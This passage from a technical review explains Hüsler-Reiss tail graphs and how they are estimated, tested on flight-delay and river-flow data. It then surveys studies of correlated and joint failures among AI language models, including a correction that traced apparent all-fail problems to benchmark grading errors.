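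The picture is less helpful when some weights are negative, because no ordinary wire has a negative conductance. Röttger and Schmitz (2022), in *On the local metric property in multivariate extremes*, explain that positive weights guarantee that Γ(AC) is at most Γ(AB) + Γ(BC). In the last row of the table, Γ(AC) exceeds that sum. Negative weights also occur in practice, as they did when Röttger and Schmitz fitted Hüsler-Reiss graphs to delays at 79 US airports.

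### Reading the graph in practice

An evaluator choosing a backup for system A should look at χ or Γ, because these measure how often two systems fail badly together. The edges show which scores are still informative once we have the others. In the chain A–B–C, if we already have B's scores, also running A won't improve predictions of C's score on prompts where B does extremely badly.

Edges also depend on which systems are in the pool. If we drop B from the chain, Γ(AC) is still 2 and χ is still 0.48, but A and C now have an edge with weight 1/2. With only two systems, there is always an edge, because there is no third score to explain their dependence. Devriendt and colleagues show that to check whether two systems are conditionally independent given only some of the others, we have to recompute Θ for just the two systems and those we condition on. A report that two systems have no edge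 should therefore list every system in the pool.

An edge isn't a causal link either. The chain A–B–C could arise because developers trained both A and C on B's outputs, or because they trained B on A's outputs and then C on B's. The graph has no arrows, so it can't show which happened. In their review, Engelke and colleagues connect causal interpretation with directed graphs, which need further assumptions.

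Edges can appear even when no system in the pool affects any other. This happens in the earlier example, where each system's score is the sum of a shared, exponentially distributed difficulty and independent normal luck. When the luck has the same standard deviation as the difficulty, Γ is 2 for every pair. With three such systems, every pair has an edge with weight 1/3. A and C have the same Γ and χ as in the chain, but here they have an edge because B's score is only a noisy measure of the difficulty, so A's score adds information about the difficulty. Engelke and Hitz give a four-system version in which the normal variables are independent. The ordinary graph of those variables has no edges, but the tail graph has all six. Shared training data could act as an unrecorded common cause in the same way.

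### Why the graph must be connected

A Hüsler-Reiss graph always has a path between any two systems. If a pool split into two groups with no edges between them, the groups would have to be independent in the extremes without conditioning on any other system, which a Hüsler-Reiss model does not allow.

Suppose A is in one group and C is in the other. On the prompts where A is extreme, homogeneity requires the whole distribution of C's value to double when A's value on the Pareto scale doubles, but independence requires it to stay the same. No distribution on the positive numbers can meet both requirements.

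The only exception is asymptotic independence, where C's limiting value is exactly zero because C's score stays small relative to the threshold when A's is extreme. The Hüsler-Reiss family excludes this case because its distributions have densities, which give zero probability to any single value.

Fitting a Hüsler-Reiss graph therefore means assuming that χ is above zero for every pair of systems, including pairs with no edge. A graph of ten systems will have at least nine of the 45 possible edges even if some of the systems' extreme failures are unrelated. A fitted graph being connected is therefore not evidence that the failures are dependent.

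The assumption matters most for extrapolation. For asymptotically independent systems, such as the normal pair with correlation 0.8, the model can match the data at one threshold but overestimate joint failures at more extreme ones. The analyst needs separate evidence, such as a test of χ = 0, before relying on the model at those thresholds.

Several statisticians who commented on Engelke and Hitz's paper criticised the restriction to connected graphs. Engelke, Ivanovs and Strokorb (2022), in *Graphical models for infinite measures with applications to extremes*, relaxed it by extending extremal conditional independence to exponent measures without a density. One of their examples is a Hüsler-Reiss forest, a graph made up of separate trees. Systems in different trees have a χ of zero. Each edge within a tree has an extra parameter p, the probability that the system at one end takes part in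 an extreme event at the other end instead of staying ordinary. For two systems in the same tree,

χ = [2 − 2Φ(√Γ/2)] × (the product of p over the edges on the path between them),

where Γ is the sum along the path. If p is 0.8 on both edges of the chain A–B–C, the χ of A and C falls from 0.48 to 0.31. Engelke, Ivanovs and Strokorb left the development of statistical methods for fitting such models to later work.

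## How is a tail graph estimated, and how well has it worked?

To estimate a tail graph, an analyst estimates Γ from the most extreme observations, decides which edges to keep, and then adjusts Γ to agree with the chosen graph. For AI systems, the data would be a table of severity scores. The R package graphicalExtremes, which Engelke and colleagues use in their review, has functions for estimating Γ and for several of the graph-learning methods below.

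### From ranks to Γ

We first rank each column separately, with rank 1 for the system's worst answer. We then choose k, the number of exceedances per system, and count a system as extreme on its k worst prompts. With n prompts, rank r corresponds to a value of n/r on the Pareto scale, so the difference between two systems' log values is the log of the ratio of their ranks. On the prompts where system m is extreme, the variance of this difference is an estimate of Γ:

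Γ̂^(m)_ij = variance of log(rank for i / rank for j) over the k worst prompts for system m.

The hat marks an estimate. The invented table below shows six prompts for two systems, with k = 4.

| Prompt | Rank for A | Rank for B | log(rank for B / rank for A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | −0.41 |
| 6 | 20 | 3 | −1.90 |

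System A's four worst prompts are the first four, and the variance of the last column over them is 0.45. System B's four worst are prompts 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the variance over them is 0.85. The empirical extremal variogram Γ̂ is the average of these variances over all the conditioning systems, here 0.65. In a larger pool, the worst prompts of every other system would also contribute an estimate for A and B. Averaging makes sense for the Hüsler-Reiss family because the true variance is the same whichever system is extreme, although it can differ for other distributions.

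Prompt 6 accounts for about half of the variance in the second estimate because it ranks 20th for A, well outside A's worst four. The limiting model may describe such moderate scores poorly. Engelke and Hitz therefore fit their models by maximum likelihood with censoring, which uses only the fact that a score fell below the threshold, not its exact value.

Likelihood methods can be more accurate than the empirical variogram, but they are much slower. Hentschel and colleagues simulated 200 observations of ten variables from a Hüsler-Reiss model and estimated every entry of Γ. Maximum likelihood without censoring took about 20 minutes. The empirical variogram took about a millisecond, but its mean squared error was 2.3 times as large.

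A small k leaves few prompts and makes the estimate noisy, while a large k brings in less extreme prompts, where the limit is a poor approximation. Engelke, Lalancette and Volgushev (2021), in *Learning Extremal Graphical Structures in High Dimensions*, proved an error bound with a noise term that shrinks like 1/√k and an approximation term that grows with k/n. They set k to n^0.7, or about 630 for 10,000 prompts, and mention that analysts can also plot the estimates against k and look for a range where they are stable.

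Even if the limit held exactly and we knew each system's true distribution, an estimate from one conditioning system would have a standard error of about √(2/k) times its value, or 15% for k = 88.

### The minimum spanning tree

Because of sampling noise, a Θ computed directly from Γ̂ has practically no entries that are exactly zero, so its graph has nearly every possible edge. A learning method has to select which edges to drop.

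The graph is easiest to estimate if we assume that it is a tree, meaning a connected graph without loops. In a tree, Γ adds up along paths, so two systems without an edge are further apart than any two neighbours on the path between them. The minimum spanning tree is the tree whose edges have the smallest total Γ̂. To find it, we go through the pairs from the smallest Γ̂ to the largest and add an edge for each pair unless it would close a loop. If Γ̂ is 0.9 for A and B, 1.2 for B and C, and 1.9 for A and C, we add A–B, then B–C, and skip A–C.

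Engelke and Volgushev proved that this procedure finds the true tree with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, and their proof does not assume a Hüsler-Reiss distribution. The corresponding method for ordinary data, which uses correlations, works only for normal variables. Trees are easier to learn from extremes because homogeneity reduces the joint distribution of two systems' extremes to the distribution of a single ratio.

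If the true graph has loops, the method still returns a tree and so misses edges. Engelke and Hitz suggest starting from a tree, adding edges one at a time, and comparing the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit minus a penalty for each extra parameter. This approach is not guaranteed to find the right graph.

### Why the graphical lasso fails

For ordinary normal data, the standard way to learn a general graph is the graphical lasso. It chooses the precision matrix that maximises the likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute off-diagonal entries. The penalty sets weak entries to exactly zero, which removes their edges. The direct equivalent for a Hüsler-Reiss model is to maximise

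log Det(Θ) + ½ tr(ΘΓ̂) − c Σ_{i≠j} |Θ_ij|,

where Det is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms are a simplified log-likelihood for the normal departures, leaving out what their means reveal about Γ.

In their review, Engelke and colleagues point to work by Ying and co-authors showing that this penalty, combined with rows that sum to zero, can produce a graph with every edge. A short calculation shows why. Write w_ij for the edge weight −Θ_ij. If no weight is negative, the expression above equals

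log Det(Θ) − ½ Σ_{i≠j} w_ij (Γ̂_ij + 2c).

The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding 2c to every off-diagonal entry of Γ̂. As c grows, these entries become more alike, and a matrix Γ whose off-diagonal entries are all equal corresponds to a complete graph with equal weights.

Suppose we have perfectly estimated Γ for the chain A–B–C, with values of 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. Before we apply any penalty, the weight between A and C is zero. With c = 0.5, the three values of Γ become 2, 2 and 3. The weights on the true edges fall from 1 to 0.4, and a false edge with weight 0.13 appears between A and C. Any positive c would add this false edge.

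### EGlearn

EGlearn, the method in *Learning Extremal Graphical Structures in High Dimensions*, avoids the problem by conditioning on one system, m, at a time. Without m's row and column, Θ is an ordinary precision matrix, so standard methods can find its zeros.

For each m, EGlearn first converts Γ̂ into the covariances of the other systems' departures from m, using the earlier formula for Σ^(m). It then regresses each system's departure on those of the remaining systems. The coefficients θ minimise

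−2aᵀθ + θᵀAθ + c Σ_j |θ_j|,

where a contains the covariances between the departure to be predicted and the others, and A contains the covariances among the others. Apart from a constant, the first two terms are the mean squared prediction error. The penalty sets small coefficients to exactly zero. If the coefficient linking systems i and j is non-zero in either direction, the pair gets a vote for an edge.

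The regressions for system m give no direct information about m's own edges, so in a pool of d systems, each pair can get at most d − 2 votes. EGlearn keeps an edge if it gets more than half of the possible votes. For ten systems, there are 90 regressions, and a pair needs at least five votes out of eight.

In the chain, the only useful vote on the edge between A and C comes from conditioning on B. Suppose the estimates are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 1.8 for A and C, where the true value is 2. The estimated covariance between the departures of A and C is then ½(1 + 1 − 1.8), or 0.1, instead of zero. If c is at least 0.2, the regression still gives a coefficient of zero, and EGlearn correctly omits the edge.

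The analyst can choose c with an information criterion, which adds a penalty to the regression error for each non-zero coefficient. The penalty is 2 for the AIC, log k for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and log k × log log(d − 1) for the MBIC, a version of the BIC modified for large pools.

Under several conditions, the probability that EGlearn recovers exactly the true graph approaches 1:

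- Every system's scores have a continuous distribution, and their joint extremes approach the Hüsler-Reiss limit fast enough.
- The graph is sparse, so that no system has too many edges, and every edge is strong enough to stand out from the estimation error.
- The logarithm of the number of systems is small compared with k. The pool may therefore contain more systems than there are exceedances per system.
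- A system's neighbours do not predict the systems outside its neighbourhood too well. Statisticians call this an incoherence condition.

Pass/fail marks violate the first condition. Several near-identical versions of one model in the same pool could make the last one hard to meet.

### How well the learners recover a known graph

In their EGlearn paper, Engelke and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true graph. They generated random graphs with 20, 50 and 100 nodes, some of them trees and others with about twice as many edges. The number of exceedances k ranged from half to five times the number of nodes. They repeated each experiment 100 times and measured accuracy with the F-score, which is 1 if the estimated graph has exactly the true edges and 0 if it has none of them.

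The minimum spanning tree did best when the true graph was a tree. On the denser graphs, more data could not raise its score above a certain limit. EGlearn came close to the true graph in every setting once the sample was large enough. Choosing the penalty by BIC or MBIC worked almost as well as choosing it with knowledge of the true graph, but choosing it by AIC worked badly.

EGlearn can also use the graphical lasso in place of the separate regressions, since each reduced matrix is an ordinary precision matrix. This version performed poorly in all the simulations, even with the best possible penalty, probably because the graphical lasso requires a stronger incoherence condition. In a further set of graphs, with 19 nodes in overlapping groups of four, every simulated model met the condition for the regressions, but none met the condition for the graphical lasso. Graphs with more negative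 edge weights were harder for EGlearn to recover.

All the simulated data had Hüsler-Reiss extremes, so the experiments show how well the methods find the graph when the model is right, but not how well they work when some pairs of systems are asymptotically independent.

### Parameter shift, positive dependence and score matching

In 2023, Wan and Zhou proposed another way to handle the zero row sums. Adding a constant s to every entry of Θ turns its zero eigenvalue into d × s and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged, so the shifted matrix has an ordinary inverse. Their parameter-shift method applies a graphical lasso to the shifted matrix, with a penalty that pulls off-diagonal entries towards s, the value for a missing edge, instead of zero. The method is fast and estimates the graph and its weights together. But subtracting s again may leave rows that don't sum to zero, and the result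 is then not a valid Θ.

The EMTP2 estimator assumes a strong form of positive dependence called extremal multivariate total positivity of order 2. For Hüsler-Reiss models, this means no edge weight is negative. The estimator maximises the likelihood under that constraint and has no penalty to tune. Many weights are estimated as exactly zero because negative values would fit the data better but aren't allowed.

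If the assumption is wrong, the estimator distorts Γ. In the earlier example with Γ equal to 1, 1 and 3, the weight between A and C was −2/3. EMTP2 would set it to zero and reduce Γ(AC) to 2, raising the χ of A and C from 0.39 to 0.48. If the assumption is correct, the probability that the estimated graph contains all the true edges approaches 1 as the sample grows, but the graph may also contain false ones. In the EGlearn simulations, EMTP2 recovered the graph poorly even though the assumption held in many of them.

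Lederer and Oesting adapted score matching to extremes in 2023. The method chooses Θ so that the slopes of the model's log density match those of the data's distribution as closely as possible. These slopes do not depend on the density's normalising constant, which is slow to compute for many variables. An added penalty on the entries of Θ makes the graph sparse. As with parameter shift, the resulting estimate may not be a valid Θ.

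An analyst can also reduce the number of parameters with a coloured graph, in which edges of the same colour must have the same Γ value or the same weight. Other extensions allow for latent variables or assume that the variables fall into blocks.

### Completing Γ

The minimum spanning tree and EGlearn give a graph but no matching Γ. To get one, we keep Γ̂ for every pair with an edge and replace the other entries so that Θ is zero for every pair without an edge. Hentschel and colleagues call this matrix completion and proved that it has exactly one solution if Γ̂ is a valid variogram matrix and the graph is connected. We specify either Γ or Θ for each pair, so there are as many conditions as unknowns.

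In a tree, completion adds the values along each path, but loops change the result. Suppose four systems form a square with Γ = 1 on each side and no diagonal edges. Completion gives 4/3 for opposite corners, rather than the 2 obtained by adding along a path, because two parallel routes connect them in the electrical picture.

The completed matrix also maximises the unpenalised simplified likelihood among Hüsler-Reiss models with the chosen graph. If the graph is correct and Γ̂ approaches the true values on the edges as the sample grows, the completed matrix approaches the true Γ in every entry.

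Completion takes a fixed number of steps if every loop of four or more systems has an edge joining two systems that are not neighbours in the loop. Améndola and colleagues give a closed formula for that case. The square has no such edge, so graphs like it need an algorithm that repeats until the unwanted entries of Θ are close enough to zero.

Améndola and colleagues also studied the case where Γ̂ is degenerate, meaning its points lie in fewer dimensions than a full simplex needs. A sparse graph may still have a valid completion when the full graph does not. The number of dimensions the sparse graph needs depends on the size of its largest fully connected group of systems and on its treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

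### Flight delays at 29 airports

The most direct comparison of these methods on real data is the flight-delay study in the review by Engelke and colleagues. It uses data from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics on each airport's total daily delay in minutes from 2005 to 2020. Hentschel and colleagues had grouped 169 airports into four clusters by how often their largest delays coincided. The study used the cluster around Texas, which has 29 airports and 3,603 days with complete records.

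Engelke and colleagues estimated the models on the 1,764 days up to the end of 2010 and tested them on the remaining 1,839. They set the threshold at each airport's 95% quantile, which left k = 88 exceedances per airport in the training data. The table gives the log-likelihood of each model on the test data, where higher is better. For comparison, they included a random graph and a graph that connects any two airports with at least one flight a month between them.

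| Method | Edges | Test log-likelihood | Tuned on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | 28 | −6,435 | No |
| Random graph | 100 | −714 | No |
| Full graph | 406 | −294 | No |
| Flight connections | 129 | −9 | No |
| EGlearn | 101 | 1,123 | Yes |
| Score matching | 173 | 1,145 | Yes |
| Parameter shift | 142 | 1,192 | Yes |
| EMTP2 | 126 | 1,213 | No |
| Coloured graph | 126 | 1,341 | Yes |

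The tree was far too sparse for these data. The full graph did much better but overfitted, because it has 406 free parameters and the data have only 88 exceedances per airport. All five methods that learned a general graph from the data did better still. Which edges were chosen mattered, as well as how many. EGlearn's graph of 101 edges scored about 1,840 points higher than a graph of 100 random edges, and 1,130 points higher than the graph of actual flight connections.

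For four of the methods, Engelke and colleagues chose the tuning parameter that gave the highest likelihood on the test data. Those methods' scores are therefore too optimistic, and the ranking of the learned graphs is unreliable. The coloured graph, for example, started from the EMTP2 graph and gained 128 points after its number of colours was chosen this way. It also seemed to slightly overestimate the dependence between pairs of airports. EMTP2 has no tuning parameter, so its lead of about 1,500 points over the full graph is better evidence that a sparse graph helps.

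The parameter-shift method did not produce a valid Γ on these data. Engelke and colleagues kept only its graph and completed the empirical variogram on that graph, as they did for EGlearn and the tree.

The study also had favourable data, because clustering had already selected airports whose large delays tend to coincide, as the model requires. A pool of AI systems chosen for other reasons might not meet that requirement. Since all nine models belong to the Hüsler-Reiss family, their scores cannot show whether a different family would fit better.

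### Exchange rates and the Danube

In their original paper, Engelke and colleagues applied EGlearn to two other data sets, one of which contained 3,790 daily exchange rates of 26 currencies against the British pound. Using the MBIC with k = 319, they selected a connected graph with far more edges than a tree, many of them between South Asian currencies.

The other dataset contained river flows at 31 measuring stations in the upper Danube basin over 50 years. Several high readings can belong to the same flood, so earlier researchers had reduced the record to 428 roughly independent events. The river network provides a check, because water flowing from one station to the next should make their floods dependent. With k = 69, EGlearn found almost all the flow connections, along with other edges that may reflect shared rainfall.

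Hentschel and colleagues compared models on the same river data, using 220 events up to 1985 for estimation and 208 later ones for validation. The minimum spanning tree scored −265, the graph of flow connections −329 and the full graph −1,810. EGlearn did best with 69 edges, but the researchers had again chosen its penalty on the validation data. Even so, it was only slightly better than the tree, which had been the worst model for the airports.

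However, in the Danube graph that the MBIC selected, five stations had no path to the rest, which a Hüsler-Reiss model does not allow. Neither EGlearn nor the parameter-shift method guarantees a connected graph. The five were the only stations north of the Danube, on rivers that do not receive rainfall from the Alps, so the separation made physical sense. When Engelke and colleagues removed them, the graph of the remaining 26 stations was connected.

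When EGlearn selects a disconnected graph, its developers suggest lowering the penalty until the graph becomes connected. In their simulations, this reduced accuracy only slightly, except when the true graph was very sparse. Lowering the penalty would be a poor choice if the groups really were independent in the extremes, so an evaluator who finds two separate groups of AI systems should check for such independence before adding edges between them.

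## What has been measured about AI systems failing together?

Researchers have measured joint failure in AI mostly with pass/fail marks and multiple-choice answers, which the estimators above cannot use. Several studies found that language models' errors are related when all prompts count equally. There is much less evidence about prompts that a whole pool of models fails, and the most striking result of that kind turned out to be evaluation errors.

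### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They also analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same answer when both were wrong.

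On Helm, when both models in a pair missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some close matches were easy to explain, such as two Llama models, one of which was based on the other's language model. No public information connects Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, yet they chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

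Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how this agreement varies with the pair's characteristics. The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

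On HELM, two accurate models from different developers tend to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same developer do. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

This agreement rate doesn't measure how often models fail on the same questions. Two models could rarely fail on the same question and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. Their agreement matters for voting because a wrong answer is more likely to win when more models choose it.

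Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. Exam writers often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. If two models independently choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they agree 54% of the time. Wrong answer keys can also raise the rate, because two models that both correctly answer a question with a wrong key count as agreeing on an error. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. This could explain part of the effect of accuracy in the table.

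Kim and colleagues also studied more than two systems at a time by simulating a job market. Each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. The 20% is not the rate at which different models all failed together, because some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected, and some firms picked the same model.

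### Errors measured against a shared outcome

Other studies use numerical errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes/no questions that had already been resolved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Pearson correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean to 0.78.

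Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise. However, errors defined in this way can be highly correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities completely at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.083. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then

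0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75,

which is almost as high as the correlation that Spiro found.

The three models' forecasts were quite different. Spiro's figures for accuracy, bias and correlation imply that the difference between two models' forecasts had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair. Correlating the forecasts separately for questions that turned out yes and questions that turned out no would remove the effect of the shared outcome and better measure how similar the models are.

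The same problem affects another result from Kim and colleagues. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand, and subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because the same errors were subtracted from both models' ratings.

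### A normal copula for model errors

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study which models to combine when there is only enough money to query a few. They describe the models' errors with the normal copula, the same assumption that underlies the tetrachoric correlation. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, each model j has a hidden variable

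Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is a normal variable common to all the models and ξ_j is model j's own normal noise. The model gives a wrong answer when Z_j is low enough.

For true/false questions, Turkmen and colleagues prove that adding more models cannot reduce the error rate to zero. If each model has accuracy α, above one half, even the best possible rule for combining an unlimited number of answers is wrong with probability

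Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ).

In a very large pool, the models' own noise averages out, so the share of wrong answers depends only on U. When U is low enough, more than half of the models are wrong, and no rule can detect this from the answers alone. For models that are 80% accurate, the probability that more than half are wrong is 3.0% when ρ is 0.2 and 11.7% when ρ is 0.5.

By contrast, the all-fail rate in the same model falls to zero as the pool grows, as long as ρ is below 1. A large pool almost always includes an AI system with the right answer, but the combining rule can't identify which one it is.

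Turkmen and colleagues tested their selection method on medical exam questions, general exam questions and film reviews. They report that errors simulated from the normal copula resembled those of real models. This supports the copula as a description of ordinary errors, but pass/fail marks cannot show whether χ is zero, as the copula implies.

### The common-shock model

In June 2026, Chen reported joint failures that the normal copula did not seem to explain. A later audit showed that none of them was genuine, but the statistical argument is still useful.

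The 67 models mentioned earlier came from 21 providers and were tested on 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set. According to the original marks, every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The normal copula with a single common factor predicted 2.1%, and one with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%. Chen attributed the difference to a shared failure mode and described it with a common-shock model.

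In this model, a prompt defeats every system with probability π. On the remaining prompts, each system fails independently with probability α₀. The all-fail rate for m systems is therefore

β(m) = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ.

As the pool grows, the second term disappears and the rate levels off at π. Under the normal copula, the rate keeps falling towards zero.

For example, if π is 1/4 and α₀ is 1/3, each system fails on half of the prompts, and each pair fails together on a third. A normal copula with ρ = 0.5 gives the same two rates. In that copula, all m systems fail when −U is larger than all m noise terms. −U and the noise terms are m + 1 independent variables with the same distribution, so the chance that −U is the largest is 1/(m + 1).

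| Number of systems | All-fail rate, common shock | All-fail rate, normal copula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 25.0% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 25.3% | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 25.0% | 9.1% | 2.8 |
| 67 | 25.0% | 1.5% | 17.0 |

The two models have the same failure rates and pairwise correlations, like the two pools in the earlier three-system example. With a few systems they are hard to tell apart, but with 67 they differ by a factor of 17. Chen proved that for any common-shock model of this kind, the ratio is 1 for two systems and grows without limit as more are added. In the June marks, the ratio rose from 1.0 for pairs of systems to about 2.5 for the full pool.

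In Chen's simulations, a normal copula underestimated the all-fail rate far more under a common shock than under ordinary tail dependence. Chen simulated the latter with a Clayton copula, under which the hidden variables are asymptotically dependent, and calibrated the normal copula to the resulting pairwise correlations. With 53 systems and a tail dependence coefficient of 0.71, the normal copula underestimated the all-fail rate by a factor of 4. With a coefficient of 0.84, the factor was only 2.6, because stronger tail dependence also raises the pairwise correlations used in the calibration. For a common shock affecting 5% of prompts, the factor exceeded ten million.

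### The September 2026 correction

Chen published the correction on a web page about the study, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 of the MATH-500 failures to the evaluation: 16 involved defective grading and one involved a truncated answer. Some reference answers had forms such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. The corrected count is 0 out of 330.

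Most of the other joint failures disappeared as well. The table lists the June counts only for comparison.

| Benchmark | June count, now superseded | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics problems) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro (general exam questions) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

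The audited results also include AIME, another mathematics competition, where every problem was solved by at least one model. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to answer directly. Raters who did not know the results judged the one remaining question ambiguous.

The correction for the programming problems used special checkers for tasks with several correct outputs. In June, Chen had removed the options from the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond questions and concluded that the open format was causing joint failures. But most of the ten questions that every model failed could not be answered without their options. Chen then screened out questions with this problem before collecting new data, leaving 54.

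Five language models graded the free-text answers to those 54 questions. Under the main rule, every question received at least one correct answer. When Chen counted an answer as correct only if all five graders accepted it, four questions received no correct answers. The same answers therefore give an all-fail rate of 0% or 7%, depending on how strict the grading is.

The marking errors on MATH-500 affected many more than the 17 problems. The best model's accuracy rose from 83.6% in June to 98.8% after the correction, a difference of about 50 problems. At least 33 of these must be problems that some models had already passed under the old marks. The average correlations of 0.53 and 0.78 given earlier for the 67 models also come from the June marks. They still show how much the choice of coefficient matters, but they are not reliable estimates of how closely the models' failures are related.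 Chen does not appear to have revised the paper, so readers may still find the June figures there.

Zero joint failures in 330 problems gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1.1% for the all-fail rate, so such failures may still happen. A single correct answer among the 67 models also keeps a problem out of the count, so particular groups of three or four models could still fail together fairly often. Chen has released the full table of marks, so others could check smaller groups.

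The correction also changes the practical conclusion. In June, joint failures appeared to limit how well a pool of models could do on open-ended tasks. The corrected limit is close to 100%, and the difficulty is knowing which model to trust on each question. On MATH-500, a pool could gain little anyway, because the best model alone misses only about four problems.

### How faulty questions imitate joint failures

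A reference answer that no response can match acts exactly like the shock in Chen's model, because it makes every system fail, however different the systems are. The growing ratio of observed to predicted all-fail rates correctly indicated a common cause, but that cause was in the grader.

A few faulty questions can greatly raise a bulk correlation. Suppose 5% of the questions in a test are faulty and two systems both fail all of them, while each system independently fails 5% of the sound questions. Each system then fails 9.75% of all questions, and they fail together on 5.2%. Their Pearson correlation is 0.49, although their failures on the sound questions are unrelated.

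Faulty prompts would affect the tail even more. With 330 prompts and a threshold at each system's 95% quantile, as in the flight-delay study, each system has about 16 exceedances. If 16 faulty prompts gave every system its worst severity scores, they would account for all of these exceedances, and the estimated χ would be about 1 for every pair, even if the systems' other failures were independent. An evaluator should therefore check the most extreme prompts before fitting a tail graph, because a share of faulty prompts that hardly affects average accuracy can determine the whole result.

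AI models also fail together on medical exam questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared twelve models from six providers on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. All twelve answered 1,448 questions correctly, and all twelve missed 107, or 3.5%. On average, the models missed a little under a fifth of the questions. If twelve models each missed a fifth independently, they would all miss the same question about once in 240 million questions.

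On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight of the models gave the same answer. Some questions had corrupted text in their options, and others depended on whether a qualified research finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Nananukul and Kejriwal asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed.

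If the audit is right, 42 questions remain that all twelve models got wrong, or 1.4% of the total. This figure could be too high, because the auditing model may have missed some faulty answer keys. It could also be too low, because the auditing model may share the other models' mistakes and have wrongly marked the key as faulty in some genuine joint failures. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions.

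Joint failures on this scale were not the main obstacle to combining the models. The all-fail rate of 3.5% limits any vote to 96.5% accuracy, but a majority vote of all twelve models reached only 88.0%, slightly below the best single model's 88.3%. The best group of four, chosen after the results were known, reached only 89.4%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite an earlier estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. Both leaderboards in the study by Kim and colleagues used MMLU questions, which makes it more plausible that wrong answer keys contributed to the agreement between accurate models.

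### Finding faulty questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for finding such questions. The common practice of summarising a model by its average score makes sense if all the questions measure a single ability. In that case, a model that passes one question should be more likely to pass any other. The method calculates each question's tetrachoric correlation with every other question, across all the models, and takes the average. A low or negative average suggests that the question may be faulty. For example, the answer key may be wrong, so that strong models fail the question and weaker ones sometimes pass.

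Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these questions had flaws. Grading was often the problem. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the grader rejected "$7.00" because the reference answer was "$7". The researchers also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading.

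The method works better with more models and with models from more organisations. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models that share training data and design give similar responses, which can hide flaws in the questions.

However, this method cannot assess a question that every model fails, because the marks are all the same and their correlation with the marks on other questions is undefined. Only these questions count toward the all-fail rate, and an evaluator has to check them by reading the question, the answer key and the responses.

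Some evaluators now routinely review the questions that no model solves. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sent every such question back to its author for another review. It had also accepted questions only if at most three of five models answered correctly. Joint failures are common by design on such a benchmark, so their frequency doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) divides models' apparent failures into three types. In a model error, the problem and the reference solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is correct but the grader rejects it, often because it is written in a different but equivalent mathematical form. In a benchmark error, the problem or the reference solution is defective. A study of joint failure should count only model errors.

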